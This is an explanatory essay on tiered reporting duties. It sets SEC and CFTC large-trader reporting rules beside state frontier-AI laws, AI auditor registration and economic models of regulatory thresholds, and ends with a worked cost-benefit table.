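# Tiered reporting duties for high-risk actors: large traders, AI auditors and users of high-capability models

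## What is a tiered reporting duty?

A tiered reporting duty is a legal duty to disclose more information as an actor's size, activity, access or risk increases. Under United States securities law, for example, an investor who buys 100 shares of a listed company has no form to file. A fund that trades 2 million shares in a day must identify itself on Form 13H to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets. The fund must report because of its scale, even though it has done nothing wrong. According to the SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011), the agency wants this information so that it can reconstruct trading after unusually volatile periods and judge how large traders affect the market.

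Lawmakers use tiered duties in many fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, mentions online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union and US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Lawmakers have recently begun to apply such duties to developers of the most compute-intensive AI models. Whether they also suit the firms that audit AI systems, or the people who use the most capable ones, is a newer question, and there is little law on it so far.

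### The parts of a duty

A full description of a tiered reporting duty includes whom it covers, what quantity it measures, and the level at which an actor must report. It also includes what the actor must disclose, to whom and how often, whether the public may read the disclosure, and what the actor risks by failing to report.

An actor could stay below a reporting threshold by splitting its activity among entities it controls, so some rules count those entities together. Under Rule 13h-1, the regulation behind Form 13H, a person's trading includes trading through others whom that person controls. The SEC (2012) presumes control where someone can vote 25% or more of a company's voting securities. California's law on AI developers likewise adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

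Rule 13h-1 measures gross trading. A fund that buys a million shares in the morning and sells them in the afternoon ends the day with no position, but it has traded 2 million shares and must file. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Large Trader Reporting* (2017) explains that the threshold applies to all of a person's trading combined, even if the trades were in forty different companies.

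Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. A trader counts as large on reaching any one of four values: 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. Khan (2026), an individual investor, asked the SEC in *Petition for Rulemaking to Modernize the Identifying Activity Level Thresholds* to at least double these values, which had not changed since 2011. The quantity used in a threshold is usually a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk the regulator cares about. Trading volume is not dangerous in itself, but a trader with little of it is unlikely to disturb a market.

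Some laws set more than one threshold. Advisers to hedge funds and other private funds must report to US regulators on Form PF once they manage $150 million in such funds. A second threshold, at $1.5 billion, defines "large" hedge fund advisers. In April 2026, the regulators proposed raising the lower threshold to $1 billion, the law firm Orrick (2026) reported. California's AI law also has two thresholds. A developer that meets only the computing-power threshold must publish a short report with each new model, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions. If the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

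Some reporting duties require an actor to disclose little more than its identity, while others require a judgment. Form 13H mainly identifies the trader and its brokers. The value of a catastrophic risk assessment depends on how well the company did the work, which an official cannot check against a list of accounts. Timing also varies. A large trader files promptly after first crossing the threshold and again within 45 days of the end of each calendar year, with a correction after any quarter in which the information has gone out of date. A trader that stays below the threshold for a full calendar year may file for inactive status, and then does not have to file again until it crosses the threshold.

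Reports to regulators are often confidential. The agencies collect Form PF data confidentially, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes, and use them in examinations and investigations. One company can owe both public and confidential reports. Under the California statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a large developer publishes a report on each new model on its own website. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company. The state's public records law does not cover those summaries.

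Penalties can also be tiered. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. Both states also require smaller developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but their penalty clauses name only large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report one would break the law without facing these fines.

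### Status, events, licences and general disclosure

Discussions of reporting often run together four arrangements that work quite differently.

A status duty applies because of what the actor is. An investment manager with discretion over at least $100 million in listed US shares must file Form 13F every quarter, even if nothing notable happened. Filing Form 13H is also a status duty.

An event duty applies because something has happened. In California, a developer of a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over the model that causes death or injury, within 15 days of discovering it. A bank's duty to report a suspicious transfer is also an event duty. The weakness of event duties is that a regulator may not notice a missing report. If a known large manager files no Form 13F, the regulator can see the gap. If a developer files no incident report,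 there may have been no incident, or the developer may have missed it or chosen not to report it. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory systems, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Legislators can combine status and event triggers, as the AI laws do by requiring incident reports only from developers above the computing threshold.

A pure reporting duty gives the regulator information but no veto over what the actor does, whereas a licensing rule requires the actor to have permission. California's Board of Accountancy licenses accountants, and someone without that authority may not practise public accountancy, however much they are willing to disclose. Size can trigger a licensing requirement as well as a reporting duty. Under one programme of the federal Clean Air Act, a facility needs a permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of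 a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons in certain listed categories such as chemical plants.

The boundary between a reporting duty and a licence is not always sharp. New York's law forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer renews it every two years. This is formally a filing requirement, but it is much like a licence because the developer may not operate without meeting it. The difference is that the conditions are filing and payment, not an official's opinion of the company's safety.

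Finally, some reporting duties have no tiers and apply to everyone who carries on an activity, whatever their size. Under an existing law that CalMatters summarises, developers that offer generative AI systems to the public in California must post documentation about their training data. The duty is the same for a start-up as for the largest laboratory.

### Who reports on whom

Regulators can get information from the actor itself or from an intermediary, a business that stands between the actor and the market and sees what its customers do. Large-trader reporting uses both. The trader files the form and receives an identification number, which it gives to its brokers. The brokers record that number and the time of the trade with each transaction, and provide the records to the SEC on request.

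Brokers also have some responsibility for large traders who fail to identify themselves. If a broker knows or has reason to know that a customer is a large trader without a number, it must treat the customer as an "Unidentified Large Trader", assign a substitute code that begins with ULT, and keep the customer's name, address, tax number and account opening date.

Each channel can catch large traders that the other would miss. Suppose a fund trades 700,000 shares at $10 through each of three brokers on the same day. Its total is 2.1 million shares, worth $21 million, so it has crossed the threshold. Each broker sees only $7 million of trading, and the rule does not require it to count trades made through other brokers, so only the fund can work out the total. If a fund instead makes all its trades through one broker and neglects to file, it will still show up in that broker's records.

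In AI, the natural intermediary is the company that gives customers access to a model. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a provider to verify who its customers are and often what they intend to do, would give that company roughly the broker's role. Like a broker, the company could miss some of a customer's activity, because the customer can spread its work over several providers.

Bommasani and colleagues favour a system in which developers must report harmful incidents and users may do so voluntarily, and California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. In these systems, users report on something a model did. A duty on users to tell a government about their own identity, purposes or activity would be different, and closer to Form 13H.

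An auditor also reports on someone else, but its client hires it, and the report need not go to the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a California law of September 2026 under which a registered AI auditor gives its report to the company it audits. The state agency instead receives information about the auditor.

### The actors in AI and the measure of training

The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The provider supplies access to it, for example through an app or a programming interface. The two are often the same company, though a cloud business can provide a model that someone else developed.

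An AI auditor is an outside person or firm that checks an AI system, or its developer's controls, against a stated standard or law. An independent evaluator tests models or reviews a developer's claims about risk, and may do so without certifying compliance. The distinction is still unclear. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the auditor bill described an auditor as anyone who "assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party", which on its face could include many evaluators. That version of the bill narrowed the scope by defining a covered audit as one that a state statute requires an independent third party to perform.

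Users range from a student with a chatbot to a government laboratory. A tiered duty concerns high-capability model users, meaning people or organisations with access to a model, or to a less restricted version of one, that could materially help with a cyber or biological attack. A company can have several of these roles at once. A developer that uses its own unreleased model for research is also a user of that model, and probably one of the heaviest, which is why state laws require separate reports on internal use.

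Most AI laws with tiers sort developers by training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have decimal places. The usual threshold in US state law is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A computing cluster that performed ten billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

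FLOP here means the total number of operations, not to be confused with FLOPS, the number of operations per second. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so a model can cross the threshold after its first version is finished. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, as its default test for models that pose systemic risk.

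Compute, like trading volume, is a proxy. It is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. It is much less useful for auditors and users, because an auditor may train no models, and a user's risk depends more on which model it can access, and for what purpose, than on its own computing.

### Where the duties fall today

The most relevant state laws target developers. California enacted its law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Its law went further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts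 AI Safety Law*, 2026).

That requirement gives outside auditors a statutory task, but the developer must still arrange the audit. Auditors are only now becoming subject to duties of their own. California's registry for AI auditors must open by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. Registered auditors will have to meet independence standards, and the state agency will publish information about them.

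Reporting duties for users are even less developed. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before the RAISE Act's final amendment, noted that the law does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. Today, the company that controls access to a restricted model largely decides what users must disclose, and receives the information. Most requirements for users to report to a government are still proposals.

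## How does large-trader reporting work?

Since December 2011, Rule 13h-1 has required large traders to identify themselves to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by filing Form 13H. Users of powerful AI models have no similar duty to a federal agency. Form 13H lists no trades, so the SEC can learn little about the market from it until someone combines it with the brokers' records.

### Why the SEC wanted the rule

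US share prices fell sharply in October 1987 and again in October 1989, and the SEC struggled to find out why. Congress concluded that the agency lacked the authority to gather the trading information it needed. In the Market Reform Act of 1990, Congress let the SEC require large traders to identify themselves and brokers to keep records of those traders' transactions.

The SEC took 21 years to put this power into effect, and it adopted neither of its first two proposals. The first, in 1991, would have covered anyone who traded 100,000 shares, or $4 million worth, within 24 hours. Commenters objected to the threshold, the cost and the duty to supervise compliance. The second, in 1994, set the threshold at 200,000 shares worth at least $2 million, or $10 million worth of any number of shares.

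The SEC instead relied on "blue sheets", which were originally questionnaires it mailed to brokers about trading in a security. An electronic version, the Electronic Blue Sheets system, replaced them in the late 1980s. As the SEC explained when it adopted Rule 13h-1, this system worked well for investigations such as those into suspected insider trading in a few securities over a short period. It worked badly for reconstructing a whole market, because the records included neither the time of each trade nor a common identifier for the trader. If a fund used ten brokers, investigators had to work out that ten sets of records belonged to one fund. They could sometimes infer the order of trades if the price had moved steadily in one direction, but this was slow and unreliable.

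The SEC proposed the present rule in April 2010. About three weeks later, on May 6, the prices of many US shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff at the SEC and its counterpart for futures markets reported that reconstructing even a few hours of such a day was an enormous undertaking, with millions of trades to collect and check. The crash gave the SEC a new example of the problem that Congress had identified after 1987. The agency also pointed to high-frequency traders, firms whose automated systems trade very rapidly and which, by most estimates, accounted for at least half of the market's volume.

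### Who is the large trader?

The rule is based on who makes the trading decisions. A large trader must exercise "investment discretion", meaning the authority to decide what an account buys or sells, or making those decisions in practice even if somebody else is formally responsible. Owning the securities is not enough. If a mutual fund hires an investment adviser to choose the shares it buys, the adviser has to count the trades. In a workplace pension where employees pick from a menu of investments, the SEC treats the employees as having the discretion, so neither the trustee who carries out their instructions nor the employer who drew up the menu has to count those trades.

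Under the rule, trading by every company that a parent company controls counts towards the parent's total. Suppose a holding company owns all of a brokerage and all of an investment adviser, and the brokerage owns 33% of a separate trading firm. The trading firm's volume counts towards the group's total because the brokerage's stake is above the 25% at which the SEC presumes control. The holding company can file one form for the whole group, or the brokerage and the adviser can each file if together they cover every account the holding company controls.

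Some financial groups objected to group-wide filing because a parent company often knows little about its subsidiaries' daily trading. One worried that such a filing would suggest weak "firewalls", the internal barriers that stop one part of a group from learning what another part is doing. The SEC replied that a subsidiary need only send its parent two totals, the number of shares and their value, without naming any security.

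A stronger objection is that one number for a whole group may hide which unit made a suspicious trade. The SEC responded by letting groups add a three-digit suffix for each unit. It encouraged suffixes but did not require them, so the detail in the records depends partly on what each group finds convenient. With a shared number, though, the agency has fewer filers to deal with and can see all the trading under common control.

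### What counts towards the threshold?

Suppose a fund buys 1.2 million shares and sells 0.9 million in one day, all at $8 a share. Its holdings grow by only 300,000 shares, but the rule adds purchases and sales together, so the fund has traded 2.1 million shares and crossed the daily threshold of 2 million. Although the trades are worth $16.8 million, which is less than the $20 million threshold, reaching either threshold is enough.

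The SEC reasoned that heavy trading can affect a market whatever the trader's net position, so the method applies even if one trade hedges another. The rule also forbids traders from separating their accounts to stay below the threshold.

For shares that cost more than $10, a trader reaches the dollar level before the share level. At $100 a share, trading 200,000 shares in a day is enough to qualify. The monthly levels cover steady traders who stay below the daily levels. For example, a fund that trades a million $8 shares every day never reaches a daily level, but it reaches the monthly level of 20 million shares in a month with 20 trading days.

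An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price. The rule counts an option on a company's stock as the number of shares it covers, usually 100 per contract. A trader who buys 50,000 shares and 500 options on the same stock has therefore traded 100,000 shares under the rule. For options on a share index, the trader multiplies the number of contracts by their price and by the index's multiplier. In the release's example, 200 contracts at $400 with a multiplier of 100 come to $8 million. If the holder later uses an option to buy the shares, that purchase does not count again.

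Some transactions do not count because they differ from an ordinary decision to buy or sell in the market. They include gifts, distributions from a dead person's estate, transactions under a court order and share awards to employees. In response to comments, the SEC added mergers, stock loans and companies' purchases of their own shares to this list. It refused to exempt charities. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a medical research charity, had argued that charities trade infrequently and only to support their charitable work, but the SEC answered that they too can make large investment decisions.

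Some dealers can assemble the basket of shares that an exchange-traded fund holds and give it to the fund in return for new fund shares. The dealer's purchases in the market count towards its trading total, but handing the basket to the fund does not.

These exclusions affect only who must register. If the SEC requests a large trader's records, the trader's brokers must report the excluded transactions too. The SEC decided this after brokers explained that their systems might not be able to filter those transactions out.

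The rule covers only shares and options listed on US exchanges. European and Swiss banking associations warned that investors could get the same economic exposure through swaps or futures, which would not count. The SEC replied that the associations had offered no data, and that Congress had just ordered new regulation of swaps. But the gap was real, and the investment firm Archegos later used swaps to take on enormous exposure to US shares before it collapsed in 2021.

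The SEC chose these levels mainly because they equal roughly 0.01% of the daily volume and value of trading in the securities the rule covers. This supports calling the trading substantial, but it does not show that a trader of this size can disturb a market. One commenter suggested a daily level of $100 million, and others wanted higher levels without naming any. Several commenters complained that the rule would cover people who rarely trade. The SEC replied that the 1990 statute concerns large volumes, however infrequent, and kept its levels.

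### What the trader files

The fund in the example must file Form 13H "promptly". Commenters asked what this meant, and some suggested 30 days. The SEC settled on 10 days in normal circumstances, so the fund should file by March 12.

The form has six parts:

1. The types of business in the group, with a general description of the trading strategy. A phrase such as "options market maker" is detailed enough.
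2. The other forms that the trader, and any affiliates that make investment decisions, file with the SEC.
3. Any registrations with the futures regulator, and each entity's main foreign regulator.
4. An organisation chart and a list of the relevant affiliates.
5. The trader's legal form and the names of its partners, directors or executives.
6. Every broker where the trader or a relevant affiliate has an account, and the services that each broker provides.

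An intentional false statement on the form is a federal crime. The SEC can ask a large trader for further details that help identify it and its accounts.

The draft form would also have required traders to list every brokerage account number. One investment adviser told the SEC that its clients had more than 400,000 accounts and that it kept no list of the numbers, because its software did not need them to send instructions to brokers. Others pointed out that account numbers sometimes contain clients' personal information. The SEC dropped the question because brokers already had the numbers and could supply them when investigators needed them.

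The fund's next deadline is February 14, 2027, for the annual filing, unless it has to correct the form sooner. Under the rule, it can file for inactive status only after a full calendar year below the threshold. Because 2026 includes the busy day in March, the first year that can count is 2027, so the fund can't file for inactive status until January 2028, almost two years after that day.

An inactive trader can also ask its brokers to stop tagging its accounts. If it crosses the threshold again, it must promptly tell both its brokers and the SEC.

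A firm can also register before it reaches the threshold. The SEC added this option after a commenter noted that firms near the threshold would otherwise have to keep checking their trading totals. A firm that registers early takes on all the duties of a large trader, so the option mainly suits firms that expect to reach the threshold anyway.

### What the brokers do

A trader that gives a broker its large trader identification number (LTID) must say which accounts the number covers. The broker attaches the number to those accounts, so nobody has to enter it with each order.

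For each transaction in those accounts, the broker records the security, price, quantity, exchange and time, and whether it was a purchase, a sale or a short sale (a sale of borrowed shares). Brokers already had to keep most of this under the blue-sheet rules. The SEC pointed out that only the LTID and the time of the trade were new. It had lacked both when it tried to reconstruct market activity.

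Brokers send the records to the SEC only when the agency asks, but they must have them ready on the morning after the trade, even if that is a Saturday or a holiday. A broker normally has until at least the start of the next business day to respond, though the SEC can demand same-day delivery in unusual circumstances, such as the morning after a crash. Brokers had asked for more time, and one group first suggested ten business days. The SEC predicted in 2011 that it would send each affected broker about 100 requests a year.

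Brokers must also watch for Unidentified Large Traders, customers who should have registered but did not. A broker can protect itself by adopting reasonable procedures to identify customers whose trading through its own accounts reaches the threshold, keeping the extra records on them, and telling them that they may have to register. But if it knows in some other way that a customer is a large trader, it cannot ignore that.

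Some brokers protested that this made them gatekeepers, and two industry groups asked whether they would have to turn such customers away. One warned that doing so would only drive the customers to less careful brokers. The broker has to notice these customers, keep records and warn them, but the SEC confirmed that it may continue to trade for them. The SEC left customers to make the final decision about whether they are large traders, because they may know something that the broker does not. For example, someone who trades $22 million of shares through one broker in a day may not have made the investment decisions, and so may not be a large trader.

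Foreign intermediaries limit how much a broker can notice. If a Swiss bank sends orders to a US broker on behalf of ten clients, the broker may know only the bank, and the rule does not require the broker to identify the clients. A client whose trading decisions are large enough must still file Form 13H, wherever it lives, but the US broker is unlikely to notice if it doesn't. An AI company that sells access through resellers would have similar difficulty noticing users who fail to report.

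### What the system was expected to cost

The SEC expected about 400 large traders to file and about 300 brokers to need new procedures. It estimated that each trader would spend 20 hours on the initial work, costing about $3,300, and 17 hours a year afterwards, costing about $2,500 a year.

The SEC estimated that adapting record systems would cost each broker an average of $106,060, or $31.8 million for all 300. That is about 24 times the initial cost for all the traders together. Much of the expense came from programming systems to capture the time of each trade in a form that brokers could report.

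Commenters thought these figures were too low. One firm estimated that it would have to spend $3 million to $4 million on its systems. An industry group estimated that monitoring customers would cost between $30 million and $750 million a year, compared with the SEC's estimate of $1.2 million. The highest figure assumed that 1,500 brokers would each need a full-time compliance employee. In response, the SEC narrowed the wording of the monitoring duty so that a broker had to consider only information on its own books. It kept its own estimates, but these were averages, and firms with old or poorly connected systems could face much higher costs. Both sides were forecasting, and they disagreed largely about how much checking the duty would involve.

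One commenter also disputed the estimate of 400 traders and thought that options traders alone could reach that number. The SEC replied that it was counting parent companies, and that one filing would often cover several trading businesses.

### Who can see the reports?

Traders submit Form 13H through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic system that companies also use for public filings, but Form 13H filings are not public. Under the 1990 statute, nobody can compel the SEC to disclose large-trader information, and the information is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The protection also covers the trading records that brokers send.

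The SEC cannot, however, withhold the information from Congress. It may give it to another federal agency that requests it for purposes within that agency's jurisdiction, and it must obey a federal court's order in a case brought by the United States or the SEC. The rule also gives traders no assurance about how the SEC's own investigators may use the data, which the agency collects partly for enforcement.

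The case for secrecy is strongest for the trading records, because competitors could use them to work out a firm's strategy. The SEC found from the statute's history that Congress had this danger in mind. The form's list of brokers can also be sensitive, since, as one commenter noted, news of a large client leaving could move the share price of a publicly traded broker. The SEC is strict about confidentiality and would not confirm to a broker whether a customer had become inactive.

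One commenter argued that the rule might violate constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and the taking of private property. The SEC disagreed, citing a February 2011 federal appeals court decision that held that disclosure to the agency was not a taking.

### How futures reporting differs

The US futures markets had a large-trader system long before the stock markets did. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat or a share index, at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, requires brokers, clearing members and certain exchanges to report the positions of the largest traders in futures and options (CFTC, 2024). A clearing member is a firm that settles trades with the clearing house, which guarantees them.

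When a trader's position at a firm reaches a set level at the close of trading, the firm includes it in its daily report to the CFTC. The level varies by commodity. The firm also files Form 102, which identifies the account and who owns or controls it. The CFTC can then require the trader to complete Form 40, which asks about the trader's business and the people and companies behind its trading.

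A large stock trader has to work out its own total and report itself to the regulator, while the regulator usually learns about a large futures trader from the trader's broker. This saves the futures trader much of the counting, but a trader that divides a position among several firms may go unreported because each firm sees too little of it.

The two systems also differ in that the CFTC's reports measure positions, while the SEC's threshold measures trading. A trader who buys 5,000 futures contracts in the morning and sells them all before the close has no position left for the CFTC's daily report to show. Under the SEC's approach, both the purchase and the sale would count. If another trader builds up a large futures position over six months and then holds it, the position appears in the CFTC's reports every day, even if the trader makes no trades. A stock investor who accumulated shares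 as slowly might never reach the SEC's threshold. Position reports are better suited to finding someone who could corner a market or suffer a dangerous loss, and trading records are better suited to explaining sudden price movements.

The SEC also used the futures system to answer fears that reporting would drive business abroad. In 1990, a Senate committee observed that large traders had generally stayed in the US futures markets despite having to report. This offers some reassurance, though the stock rule placed duties on different firms and measured different activity.

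### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFTC has been trying to modernise its reports. Its *Large Trader Reporting Requirements* (2024) dropped a standard under which firms submitted data in 80-character records. The replacement adds nearly forty data elements and uses a newer file format, according to *Final Part 17 Large Trader Reporting Rule*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Firms were due to comply by June 3, 2026.

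FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends Large Trader Reporting Compliance Date for FCMs and DCMs* describes a request for more time from the Futures Industry Association, which complained that the CFTC's testing portal was still closed more than six months after the agency published its new large-trader reporting rule. In January 2026, CFTC staff said that they would not recommend enforcement until 18 months after completing preparatory steps, which delays the new reports until at least July 2027 (CFTC, 2026). Firms must keep reporting under the old requirements until then, so the regulator still receives data. The delay shows how long a change of format can take, even in a system that firms already use every day.

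The main change in the stock markets concerns the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows orders for US shares and options from when a customer places them until they are executed or cancelled. When the SEC adopted Rule 13h-1, the database was only a proposal, and some firms asked why they should build two systems. The SEC answered that Rule 13h-1 would be quicker and cheaper, and that including the LTID would later improve the database.

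The agency has since reversed that part of the plan, and brokers no longer have to report LTIDs to the database, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs*. The change was one of several meant to save money and reduce the personal information in the database. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) reports that an order of January 13, 2026, let the database stop collecting customers' names, addresses and social security numbers. The database's running costs had grown from an estimated $55.8 million in 2016 to a budget of more than $248 million in 2025. The database still gives each customer an anonymous code, but regulators have to get account information from a broker to identify the customer.

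This makes the older blue-sheet system more important, just as the SEC is considering whether to keep it. In April 2026, the SEC requested comments on its sources of trading data in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails*. Its concerns included privacy, cybersecurity and cost. According to *The CAT's Ninth Life*, by the law firm Katten, the options include retiring Electronic Blue Sheets or replacing them with a new system for requesting customer information, and the review also covers Rule 13h-1 and Form 13H.

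In response to the release, the brokers' trade association, SIFMA (2026), asked the SEC to end the older system, blue sheets, for shares and listed options. It proposed a secure central system through which regulators could ask who was behind a suspicious trade. SIFMA's members have an obvious interest in the change because they pay to maintain the overlapping systems, but the systems do duplicate each other.

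If the SEC agreed, it would need to revisit Rule 13h-1, which requires brokers to send large traders' records through the blue-sheet infrastructure. Without another route for those records, the agency would lose the half of the system that shows what large traders did. The concept release changes no rules, so traders' and brokers' duties remain in force for now.

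## Why should some actors report more than others?

The SEC could have required every investor to file Form 13H, but it expected only about 400 to do so. The argument for singling out a few actors in this way has four premises:

1. Some actors can cause much more harm than others.
2. The regulator cannot see the danger without information that those actors hold.
3. A report costs a small filer nearly as much as a large one.
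4. The regulator can read only so many reports.

There is reason to require reports only from actors who could do great harm and who hold information that others can't see, because reports take time and money to write and read.

### Testing the premises

*Does Size Matter?*, Bradford's economic analysis of small-business exemptions in US law, argues that the benefits of regulation depend almost entirely on how much activity it covers. For example, investors in a large securities offering have more money to lose, so accurate disclosure is worth more to them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a similar case about AI. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one company's system, a single successful attack on it could cause failures across the economy. A flaw can also spread inside a company that uses a faulty model to build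 or monitor other models.

Small firms can do a lot of damage for their size. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) cites small Chinese manufacturers that contributed far more than their share of water pollution. In the United States, production moved to small new plants that inspectors rarely visited, which seems to have worsened air quality. Regulators in both countries had been easier on small firms, and this may have caused some of the harm. Fines and lawsuits also deter small firms less, because a firm with little money cannot pay much. It is therefore safer to claim that large actors can do more harm in total than that they do more harm per unit of activity.

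Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 provides a test of whether reports reveal what outsiders could not otherwise see. It requires the auditors of larger US public companies to report on the companies' internal controls, the checks meant to keep their accounts accurate. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands are exempt. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, found that some exempt companies failed to disclose ineffective controls, which delayed a fall of $935 million in their combined market value. Investors had apparently overpaid for these shares because they did not know about the ineffective controls.

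But a report cannot reveal a problem that nobody has found. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given only 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before, and had approved the controls of the rest.

The regulator also has to decide who must report without yet knowing who is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law covered only developers whose models had shown dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. They prefer a trigger that does not depend on what a company's safety tests find, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

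The premise that small filers pay nearly as much as large ones is partly right. Bradford notes that a company prepares much the same disclosure document whether it is selling $1 million or $100 million of securities, and that somebody has to work out what the rule requires in either case. But costs do rise with size. In a survey that GAO cites, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley, while those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Audit fees also rise with size, though more slowly than revenue. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that after the Act the median company in the $75 million to $250 million size band paid 56 cents in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies above $1 billion. "Nearly as much" therefore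 exaggerates the case for audits, though it may be close to the truth for a short form. The argument for tiers still holds if costs grow more slowly than potential harm.

Estimates of compliance costs may be biased. Bradford warns that firms have a reason to exaggerate these costs and that an agency proposing a rule has a reason to understate them. Even a reliable estimate would not settle who should be exempt. In *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012) found that small firms paid proportionately more for these audits, but cautioned that this does not prove the audits cost more than they are worth.

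The limit on how much officials can read matters more for some reports than for others. A computer can sort ten thousand standard forms, but it takes an expert to judge whether a long assessment of catastrophic risk is any good. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect officials with enough time and technical competence to be scarce in AI even if money is not. The premise that officials can't read everything is therefore weak for forms like Form 13H and strong for the risk assessments that large AI developers have to summarise.

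### What the economic models show

*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) presented an early formal model. In it, a regulator taxes firms for the harm they do to others, and collecting the tax imposes costs on both the firm and the agency. Firms differ in their access to a scarce resource, assumed to be managerial ability. Brock and Evans showed that if compliance costs large firms less relative to their size, tiered rules may under certain circumstances be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, meaning that they would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

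Their result is less encouraging for real regulators than it sounds. As Kaplow notes, the government in the model can observe each firm's type, whereas a real regulator must rely on something visible, such as sales. Brock and Evans also recognised that tiers can keep inefficient small firms in business and encourage larger ones to become inefficiently small.

Kaplow's model assumes that the government sees how much each firm produces but not how efficient it is. Each unit of output harms other people, but less so if the firm complies with the regulation. Compliance costs each firm a fixed sum plus an amount per unit, and only firms whose output is above a threshold have to comply. In the central case, the most efficient firms produce well above the threshold and comply. Less efficient firms hold their output exactly at the threshold, and the least efficient would produce less than that even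 without the threshold.

Kaplow shows that it can be beneficial for firms to shrink to escape regulation. In an invented example, a regulated factory makes 1,000 units, each of which does $1 of harm. If the regulator raises the threshold to 400 units, the factory cuts its output to 400 and stops complying, so each unit now does $2 of harm. Total harm falls from $1,000 to $800. With a threshold of 600, the factory would make 600 units and total harm would rise to $1,200.

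Kaplow also found that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher threshold. A firm that is only just willing to shrink below the threshold loses as much profit from the lower output as it saves in compliance costs, so the net effect of its decision is the change in harm to others. If unregulated output is harmful enough, the best policy can be to exempt nobody, however expensive compliance is.

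These results apply only loosely to reporting. In Kaplow's model, regulation directly makes output less harmful, while a report reduces harm only if somebody acts on it or if having to report makes the filer behave better. A cheap report is unlikely to change how much a firm produces. Few funds would give up profitable trades to avoid the modest yearly cost of Form 13H, although some actors do try hard to avoid crossing a threshold. Kaplow's warnings are more relevant to expensive duties, such as annual audits.

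### When is a report worth its cost?

For inexpensive reports, a regulator can reasonably start with a simpler calculation based on Bradford's model. It should require a report when the expected harm the report prevents exceeds the filer's cost of preparing it plus the regulator's cost of reading it.

Suppose that the harm a report prevents is proportional to the filer's exposure, the amount of money that its failure would put at risk. Let *S* be the exposure, *b* the fraction of it that the report saves on average, *F* the filer's cost and *R* the cost of reading. The report is worth requiring if *b* × *S* is greater than *F* + *R*. Dividing both sides by *b* gives the threshold:

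*S* = (*F* + *R*) / *b*

In this invented example, a basic report prevents an expected loss equal to 0.02% of a fund's exposure. It costs the fund $45,000 to prepare and the regulator $15,000 to read, or $60,000 in all. The threshold is the exposure at which the prevented loss equals that cost, which is $60,000 divided by 0.0002, or $300 million.

A fuller report would prevent a further 0.01% and cost a further $200,000. Dividing $200,000 by 0.0001 gives a second threshold of $2 billion. For three funds of different sizes, the gains and losses are:

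| Fund's exposure | Net gain from the basic report | Further net gain from the fuller report |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | −$40,000 | −$190,000 |
| $1 billion | $140,000 | −$100,000 |
| $5 billion | $940,000 | $300,000 |

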